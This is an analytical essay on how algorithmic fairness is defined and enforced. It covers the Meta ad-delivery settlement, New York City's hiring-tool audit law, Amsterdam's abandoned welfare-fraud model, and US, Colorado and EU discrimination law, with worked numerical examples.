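The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, but public information about it had become scarce long before then. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, lists five Guidehouse reports. The latest dates from October 2024, with an update that December, and the page has not changed since January 2025. Five more four-month reporting periods ended before the expiry date. Guidehouse may have reviewed them without the department adding the results to the page. Austin's post was updated in December 2023 with a promise that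 Meta would add further reports there "on an ongoing basis", but it has not been updated since.

There is no known announcement of an extension, or statement from Meta about whether it still uses the system. Advertisers still have to declare what they are selling. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that in September Meta still had special categories for housing, employment and financial products. Meta could keep those categories, which also restrict advertisers' targeting options, and still loosen or switch off the adjustment of bids.

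Outsiders could test whether Meta still corrects the disparity. The formula and the limits remain public, and the method of Imana and colleagues requires only an ordinary advertising account and a voter list. At $20 for each advertisement, running all 36 pairs would cost $1,440. If an advertisement declared as housing now reached the same audience as an undeclared one, that would be strong evidence that Meta had stopped correcting the disparity. But Meta would not have to explain itself, because the court's power to demand answers came from the settlement.

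### How much did precision help?

The target's clearest benefit was that it made Meta deal with race. Without the system, the variance for sex was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 tests, while the variance for race was above 10 percent in all 18. A company that had promised only "equitable delivery" could have published just the figures for sex. The settlement set numerical targets for both sex and race and required Meta to improve in stages. Because the targets were public, independent researchers could test whether the system worked and identify which terms were too weak.

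The target also allowed Meta's reviewer, Guidehouse, to report that Meta had complied even though some advertisements reached fewer people in every group. A broad promise would not have prevented this, but a judge hearing the original complaint might have asked how many people saw each advertisement. Guidehouse's job was to check whether Meta met targets measured in impressions.

Most of these faults are reasons to make the definition more precise. The settlement could have counted people, set coverage targets by size and prohibited any fall in total reach. Supporters of precise definitions should still worry, because capable people left these gaps. Meta's engineers and the government's lawyers had months to negotiate the targets, and they either overlooked the gaps or accepted them to reach an agreement. Outside researchers described the gaps publicly in June 2025, more than two years after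 the targets took effect.

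## What did New York City and Amsterdam learn from publishing fairness measures?

New York City and Amsterdam each specified how to measure fairness but set no limit, whereas Meta had to meet a numerical limit that a judge could enforce. New York made employers publish how their hiring software treats each sex and race. Amsterdam chose a measure for its own software, which selected welfare applications to investigate. The city dropped the software after a trial.

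### New York's law on hiring software

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, a company that is hiring or promoting people, or an agency that recruits for it, may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list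 of questions and answers, adds that software for searching a bank of CVs or inviting applications is exempt, because the law covers only assessing people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion.

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two:

Impact ratio = the category's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected category

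These are some of the combinations in DCWP's own example, in which software screens CVs:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The ratio for all women compared with all men is 0.98, so comparing only by sex would miss the gaps that the combinations show. But the ratios are unstable for small categories. If the software had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio for Native American women would have been 0.90. DCWP lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2 percent of the people in the data. In this example, omitting those ratios would raise the lowest reported ratio from 0.79 to 0.81, just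 above the four-fifths rule of thumb. The employer would still have to post the category's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the missing ratio themselves.

If the software only gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

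Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same software, provided they contributed their own data or have never used the software before. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. One selects 60 men and 30 women, and the other selects 30 men and 60 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.50, but both may post the pooled ratio, which is 1.00.

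The employer must publish on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the software, at least ten business days before doing so.

The law sets no passing score, and DCWP states that it "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.30 can therefore post the figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination, and DCWP refers complaints about those to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

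### Employers decide whether the law covers them

If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 34 percent and gives interviews and references 33 percent each, the law applies. If it moves one percentage point from the score to the interviews, the law no longer applies, even though almost every hiring decision will be the same. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the employer doesn't have to publish them or explain why it considers itself exempt.

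Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. Some of the others may have broken the law, while others may not have used such software or may have used it in a way the definition doesn't cover. A website with no audit report looks the same in each case, which is the problem the title describes. Wright and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should think carefully about how much discretion to give the companies they regulate.

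The same discretion makes the posted audits a poor guide to hiring software in general, because an employer that expects an embarrassing ratio has the most to gain from reading the definition narrowly. Some employers stopped using the software instead, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), even though the city was not enforcing the law. The duty to publish affected these employers, but the published ratios don't show that effect.

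### The state audits the city

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. A rejected applicant also has little basis for a complaint if she never learns that software assessed her.

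DCWP reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the issues involved, including the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. DCWP missed these potential violations even though it had an exact formula for the impact ratio. It could have asked the city's technology office for help but seldom did, even when deciding whether the law covered a piece of software.

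DCWP had taken the 32 companies from publications that listed employers with posted audits, so both reviews examined employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them. Neither review could show how many employers without posted audits should have posted them.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found. The changes it accepted should improve how it handles the cases that reach it, but they do little about employers that wrongly treat themselves as exempt.

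Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day, and in November WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement in general under DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such software affects employees. Connecticut has drawn on New York's law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's law covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so an employer would still be covered if it gave the score slightly less weight than the interview. But Connecticut requires notices, not bias audits, so applicants there will learn that an employer uses the software but not how it treats different groups.

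### How Amsterdam chose its measure

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits came to light. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, without bias against vulnerable groups.

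Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated an applicant's risk score from 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender or nationality. Officials investigated applicants who scored above a cut-off, and could demand their bank statements and visit their homes. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

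The city considered several measures. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
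| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the false positive share because unfounded investigations do harm, and it wanted each group to bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups.

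This choice is tailored to the problem and has a stated reason, but the false positive share has a weakness. The figures imply that 53 percent of the Dutch applicants in the data did not warrant investigation, compared with 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share of wrongful flags to 13.7 percent, the model would still have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation (13.7/40.3), compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones. An applicant who had filled in the form correctly would probably care more about those rates than about the false positive share. The city also admitted that its labels for "investigation-worthy" were open to subjective interpretation, so part of the difference between the groups may come from past caseworkers' judgments.

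### Whom the city asked

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to the city's own account of the project, on openresearch.amsterdam, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The council objected to using age as a sign of risk, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. It estimated that around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

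Amsterdam removed age and some other variables from the model but continued the project. The people most affected could therefore influence the model's inputs, but they mainly objected to the whole project, and no choice of fairness measure would have resolved that objection. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to begin the pilot.

### Results before and after reweighting

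In 2022 Amsterdam ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and staff then examined the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

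To correct the model, the city made some past cases count for more than others in training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom warranted investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The designer can give each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, so that each set counts as about 50 people. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the 60 Western applicants get a weight of 0.83 and the 40 non-Western applicants get 1.25. Half of each group then warrants investigation in the weighted records, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of error.

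After the correction, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. But the correction made other disparities worse, as the theorems on conflicting measures would lead one to expect. The gap in false discovery rates and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants both grew substantially. The city had not compared full-time parents with other applicants, and the journalists found that gap later.

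### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and both of the model's earlier biases reversed. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. Lighthouse suggests the cut-off was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers usually flagged only about 7 percent of people. But a low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction.

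The city describes the pilot more favourably. It says on its project page that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. This weakens any claim about which was better.

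The accounts of bias may differ less than they appear to. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so chance could have produced it. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people, the same relative difference would be harder to attribute to chance.

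In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". Staff had wanted about another year to refine the model. The city council agreed to end the project the following April, by which time the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured bias in their work too, but had not corrected it.

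The public could learn much less from the official record than the journalists did. The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treats groups "more equally" than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, but gives no measure or figures. Officials last changed the entry in September 2025. It lists the software as out of use but still makes that claim and doesn't mention the pilot's results. The journalists obtained the model and its documentation through a public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on individuals, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

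### Comparing the two cities

| | New York City | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition | The city, for private employers | The city, for its own software |
| Measure | Impact ratio | False positive share |
| Numerical limit | None | None in the published accounts |
| Who checked | Auditors hired by employers or vendors, then DCWP, then the state | The city's analysts, then journalists |
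| What followed a poor result | Local Law 144 requires nothing | The alderman ended the project |

The lack of a limit caused problems in both cities. In New York, no impact ratio counts as a failure. In Amsterdam, it is hard to see what result would have counted as a pass, because no pilot could show with certainty that a model does not discriminate. With a limit and a rule for dealing with chance, the staff would have known what another year of work had to achieve. The city could also have held its caseworkers to the same standard.

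Amsterdam nevertheless acted on its measure, which suggests that a limit matters less when someone who can stop a system expects to answer for the results. Groot Wassink had to answer to the city council, whereas a New York employer decides for itself whether the law applies, commissions the audit, and can keep the software whatever the audit finds.

But the cities differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the definition. Amsterdam was testing one system of its own, soon after a scandal had brought down the national government. It also doubted whether the model worked, so giving it up was easier than it would be for an employer whose software saves money. Nobody knows what either city would have done with a vaguer or stricter definition.

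Rotterdam is a closer match for Amsterdam because it used a similar model to look for welfare fraud. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested the model for bias against vulnerable groups, yet it stopped using the model too. A city can therefore abandon such a model without having measured its bias.

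## Does discrimination law favour tailored definitions?

Wu and colleagues also make a legal case for tailoring, warning that "cookie-cutter solutions" risk challenges under American discrimination law, which recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, as when a lender sets a cut-off score of 620 for one group and 600 for another. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others, without sufficient justification. A lender that scores everyone partly by postcode may cause a disparate impact. In employment law, a worker who proves such an impact wins unless the employer shows that the job requires the practice. Even then, the worker can win by identifying an equally effective but less discriminatory practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

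Trying to prevent a disparate impact can lead to disparate treatment. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because using them would have promoted no Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, note that the Court did not object to what the exam's designers had done beforehand to reduce bias. They infer that the law may leave designers room to adjust software, because people seldom spend months preparing for an algorithm as the firefighters had for their exam.

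### Narrow tailoring

The American Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. A government that uses race to decide who gets something must have a compelling interest, and its use of race must be narrowly tailored. This means the use of race must serve the interest closely, go no further than necessary, and not replace a race-neutral method that would work. These limits bind governments, but Ho and Xiang note that much of the law covering private employers and lenders mirrors them.

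In this legal sense, narrow tailoring applies to a remedy, not to a definition of unfairness. Wu and colleagues want both to be narrow, but their legal argument is about remedies. A precise definition helps that argument only if it makes the remedy easier to defend, and for 20 years the leading cases on university admissions suggested that precision made a remedy harder to defend. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions system, which gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. It upheld the law school's system, which considered race "holistically" and assigned it no points.

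Ho and Xiang conclude that these cases are incompatible with most fairness methods, because software cannot favour a group without putting a number on the preference. Setting a separate cut-off for each group to equalise false negative rates is much like awarding points. Making race one input among many is unlikely to make a method lawful, since Michigan's undergraduate system had also weighed grades, test scores and other factors.

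Ho and Xiang find a more useful precedent in government contracting. Courts have let governments favour minority-owned firms, even by a stated amount, if there is a "strong basis in evidence" that the government needs to remedy discrimination in which it played a part. Suppose minority-owned firms make up 15 percent of a city's qualified contractors but win 6 percent of its contracts. If the firms' smaller size explains 4 points of that gap, the city has grounds to remedy at most the other 5. Similarly, if Michigan could have shown that its preference for the children of alumni put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have had a reason to add 20 points to their scores.

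Wu and colleagues draw their legal claim from this argument. They infer that a longer or worse history of discrimination may justify a larger adjustment, so each college should base its model on its own history. The Southern college that excluded Black students until the 1970s may have something to correct that a historically Black college does not.

Knowing the cause of a disparity can also lead to a better remedy. In an example from Ho and Xiang, a technology company predicts job performance partly from how many optional computer science courses applicants took. Minority students took fewer because they felt alienated in class, so the number is a poor measure of their ability. Giving the courses less weight for these applicants would make the predictions more accurate, whereas lowering their cut-off would leave the faulty measure in place.

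But the company did not run those classes, and the contracting cases generally require an organisation to have contributed to the discrimination it wants to remedy. The company could identify the cause exactly and still have no legal right to correct for it. Ho and Xiang accept that their approach would leave many disparities untouched for this reason. The invented lender has a stronger case because it itself failed to open branches where most of Group B live, but it would still have to show that this was discrimination and not just a business decision.

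### The 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The universities had defended their programmes as a way to gain the educational benefits of diversity, including training future leaders. The Court held that judges could not measure progress towards such goals, that the racial categories were too crude, and that the programmes had no logical end point. It said its precedents recognised only two other interests strong enough to justify the use of race: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

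Part of the ruling favours tailored definitions, because a designer who names the harm, the groups, the measure and a date for revision avoids several of the faults the Court found. But the Court also repeated that governments may not pursue a particular racial balance for its own sake. If a public university defined unfairness as a gap of more than five points between racial groups' admission rates, its goal would be measurable but probably unlawful. A precise definition therefore helps a government when it is correcting a proven wrong, but can weaken its legal position when it is aiming for equal results.

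The ruling closed off the diversity argument and left open the remedial one that Ho and Xiang had recommended. They had warned that courts might also become stricter about contracting, and in July 2023 a federal court in Tennessee did. In *Ultima Services Corp. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*, it stopped the government from presuming, when awarding contracts to small businesses, that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged. Another court had upheld the law behind that programme in 2016.

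Wu and colleagues revised their paper two years after the admissions ruling but don't discuss it. Their Southern college would now have to prove that it broke the law in the 1970s and that the effects still hold back people applying today. Ho and Xiang think a remedy can address discrimination as far back as the evidence goes. However, they cite an earlier case in which the Supreme Court treated a school district's link to past segregation as broken once the district achieved "unitary" status, meaning a court was satisfied that it had eliminated the effects of segregation.

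Designers have more freedom if they use race only to test a system, not to decide individual cases. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim argues that many ways of removing bias from a model are not disparate treatment, because nobody is entitled to the results of a flawed model. She wrote before the Supreme Court's admissions ruling, but the Court has since left some room for this view. In February 2024 it declined to review a decision that upheld the admissions policy of a selective Virginia high school. The school had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students from each local middle school, partly to increase diversity, but its assessors did not know applicants' race. A lender that compares several models and chooses the one with the smallest racial gap does something similar if none of the models uses race. But declining a case sets no precedent, so the Court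 could still rule against such methods.

### Federal policy on disparate impact

In an executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. That December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money, and other agencies have also withdrawn from enforcement. However, the president cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that housing law covers it too, so private plaintiffs can still sue for disparate impact in those areas. Many states also have their own discrimination laws.

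This shifts the legal risks of each definition for a designer. A lender that limited the gap in approval rates because it expected federal agencies to check that gap now has much less reason to limit it. If it met the limit by setting a separate cut-off for each race, the same agencies could accuse it of disparate treatment. The lender may still have good moral reasons to limit the gap, but it would be legally safer to use better data or a different model while keeping the same cut-off for everyone.

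Publishing the definition also creates evidence for people who might sue. If a lender reports that it wrongly refuses Black applicants 8 percentage points more often than white applicants, a Black applicant can use the figure in a lawsuit. If it then describes how it narrowed the gap, a white applicant may use that description. A lender that promises only "fairness" gives neither applicant much evidence. The law can therefore discourage the openness that the accountability argument depends on, unless legislators protect companies that test their own systems.

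### Colorado tries a broad definition

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of any of a dozen listed characteristics, or others that the law already protects. The definition excluded both a company's tests of its own system and efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

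Companies had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Those that used the software for important decisions generally had to assess it every year and record any metrics they used to evaluate it. But the Act didn't name a fairness measure or set a limit. The word "unlawful" meant that companies had to look to existing law, under which a lender can't be sure whether an 8-point gap is too large. One lender could have compared approval rates and another error rates, and both could have argued that they had taken reasonable care.

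Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act in April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, objecting to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to the exception for diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's argument that the Act "effectively requires" companies to use characteristics such as race and sex when they build and run their models. That argument is overstated, because a company can measure a racial gap and then choose a model that does not use race.

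The department's objection also had little to do with how broad the definition was. A law requiring racial groups' approval rates to be within five points of each other would have been much more precise, but also more open to the same objection.

The Act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, and the governor signed a replacement in May, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal had singled out the old law as an example, although Colorado had already repealed it.

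The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and does not define algorithmic discrimination. Companies must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the software's role within 30 days. People can then correct false data and ask a human reviewer to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Companies remain liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and complying with the new Act is not a defence.

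A rejected applicant in Colorado will therefore learn more about her own case than one in New York City, which requires employers to publish impact ratios. But she won't learn how the software treats her group, which she would need to know to prove a disparate impact. Colorado's attorney general is the only official who can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted for less than half a full-time position to help.

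California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California exempts some hiring software from its opt-out and appeal rules if the software works "without unlawfully discriminating". That exemption also depends on existing law to determine what counts as discrimination.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 10 requires the companies that develop them to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. They may process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Act does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable.

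Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard on managing bias. The Act originally scheduled most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the standards were late. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit would then start in December 2027 at the latest.

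The table compares these laws with New York City's Local Law 144 and the Meta settlement.

| | What counts as discrimination? | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (never in force) | A broad definition based on existing law | None | None |
| Colorado, 2026 | Existing law | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Existing law | None in the Act | None in the Act |
| New York City | Existing law | Impact ratio | None |
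| Meta settlement | Existing law | Variance | 10% and 5%, each for a required share of advertisements |

Only the settlement sets a numerical limit, and it applies to one company's housing advertisements. Legislators, whose laws cover thousands of different systems, have not set one.

### Judging each case

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European courts have good reason to leave the definition of discrimination open. European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. In indirect cases, judges decide which groups to compare, how large a disparity must be and what evidence to accept, and their answers vary with the circumstances. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and doubt that anyone could reduce it to a formula without losing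 something valuable.

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that let workers claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men qualified, compared with 68.9 percent of women. The court said the gap did not appear large enough to indicate discrimination, but that a smaller gap could if it persisted for a long time. It left the decision to the British courts. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later found that the gap did require a justification, and accepted the government's. The impact ratio was 0.89, which would pass the American four-fifths rule of thumb and narrowly fail Upstart's trigger of 0.90, but neither test covers how long the gap lasted or whether the government had a good reason for the rule.

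Wachter and colleagues do not reject measurement. They recommend that designers calculate conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, both overall and among people who are alike in some relevant way. For example, suppose an employer hires for two departments:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Women's share of those rejected | Women's share of those hired |
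|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Marketing | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 60% | 35% |

Overall, women make up 60 percent of the people rejected and only 35 percent of those hired. Within each department, however, the employer hires men and women at the same rate. The overall disparity arises because most women applied to marketing, the department that rejects most applicants. The equal rates would clear the employer if the women chose marketing freely, but not if its recruiters had steered them there. The figures cannot show which happened, so Wachter and colleagues want designers to give them to judges as evidence and let the judges decide what they mean.

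This is a strong objection to fixing one limit for every problem, but a weaker one to tailored definitions. Wu and colleagues also want the definition to depend on the context, but they want the designer to decide it in advance, whereas Wachter and colleagues leave much of the decision to a court that hears a complaint. Waiting for a court lets judges consider facts that nobody foresaw. But a lender has to choose its model before anyone can sue, and a rejected applicant may never find out that she has a case.

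### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated this choice as one between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because legislators decide in advance what is too fast, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and enforce, because drivers must predict what a court will think and each court must work out the answer.

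The better choice therefore depends partly on how often the law applies. Suppose a regulator would spend $3 million to write a rule that sets a fairness measure and limit for personal loans, or $500,000 to write a standard that requires "reasonable care". Each lender would then spend $20,000 to test its model against the rule's limit, or $70,000 on legal advice about what "reasonable" means. The rule costs $2.5 million more to write but saves $50,000 per lender, so it is cheaper overall if there are more than 50 lenders. The standard would be cheaper for a type of decision that only a few organisations make.

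That calculation leaves out the harm done by mistakes. A five-point limit would penalise some lenders that have a good reason for a larger gap and clear others that could easily eliminate a smaller one. A court applying a standard can avoid both mistakes, but courts make other mistakes, and a cautious company may give up a useful system because it can't predict what a court would decide.

Businesses in Colorado have complained about this kind of uncertainty. When they asked for more time, the attorney general's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" of the 2026 Act. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the promise was not binding and included no definition or examples. The Chamber asked the state to delay by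 at least a year or, failing that, to write its enforcement policy into the rules. It wanted leniency as well as clarity, but a consumer group could make the same complaint, since nobody can tell which violations the attorney general will ignore.

Kaplow's analysis favours precise rules for loans, job applications and other decisions that many organisations make in similar ways. It supports them less where systems are unusual or change quickly, because a regulator would have to rewrite the rule before many people had used it. Courts can also make a standard more precise over time, if later judges follow the first decisions. That requires people to bring cases and courts to publish their reasons, and a company can prevent both by settling early.

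## Does tailoring only move the discretion to whoever writes the definition?

A broad definition lets designers pick a fairness measure after they see their results. If each problem may have its own definition, they can instead write the definition to use a measure that their system already meets. *I think this is fair* reports that 109 measures have been proposed and more than 20 are widely used. Designers can also decide what counts as a separate problem.

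Suppose the invented lender uses Policy 1, which refuses 10 percent of the good borrowers in Group A and 18 percent of those in Group B. The gap of 8 points exceeds the lender's limit of 5. The lender then announces that lending to existing customers and lending to new customers are separate problems, because it knows much more about its existing customers. It writes a definition for each, with the same 5-point limit.

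| Good borrowers refused | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 24 of 480 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0 points |
| New customers | 36 of 120 (30%) | 62 of 200 (31%) | 1 point |
| Everyone | 60 of 600 (10%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 8 points |

The lender now meets its limit under both definitions without changing any decisions. Both are precise and tailored, and the stated reason for separating them is true. But half of Group B's good borrowers are new customers, compared with a fifth of Group A's, because for years the lender had no branches where most of Group B live. Dividing the customers this way hides the harm that the original definition measured.

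The same thing can happen by accident when several companies supply parts of one system. Suppose an employer uses one tool to screen CVs and another to score interviews, and each selects women at 85 percent of the rate for men. Both tools pass the four-fifths rule of thumb, but women get through both stages at 72 percent of the men's rate (0.85 × 0.85). *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends that vendors of hiring tools disclose which definitions they use, and that auditors and employers check whether conflicts between the definitions lead to discrimination.

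Wu and colleagues do little to prevent designers from choosing a convenient definition. They let the designer's incentives shape the definition, and they leave the choice of a notion of fairness to the policymaker, who explains it to the public after building the model. A company could follow this advice by testing its model privately, adopting the measure on which it did best, and then explaining that measure openly. They also require a historical justification for adjustments, but this would not stop the company, because it would not have made any adjustments.

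### Precise, specific, public and fixed in advance

The case for tailored definitions combines four properties that a definition can have separately. A definition is precise if people with the same data would agree on whether a system meets it, specific if it covers one problem, public if outsiders can read it, and fixed in advance if the designer commits to it before seeing any results. Removing one property at a time shows what each contributes.

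| Missing property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A lender promises before launch to be "fair to first-time borrowers" | Nobody can show that it failed |
| Specificity | A law limits gaps in both error rates to 5 points for every system | Some designers must equalise the wrong thing |
| Publicity | A lender writes an exact limit in an internal memo | Staff can object to a breach, but outsiders cannot |
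| Fixing in advance | A lender tests its model, then writes definitions that it meets | It had no chance of failing |

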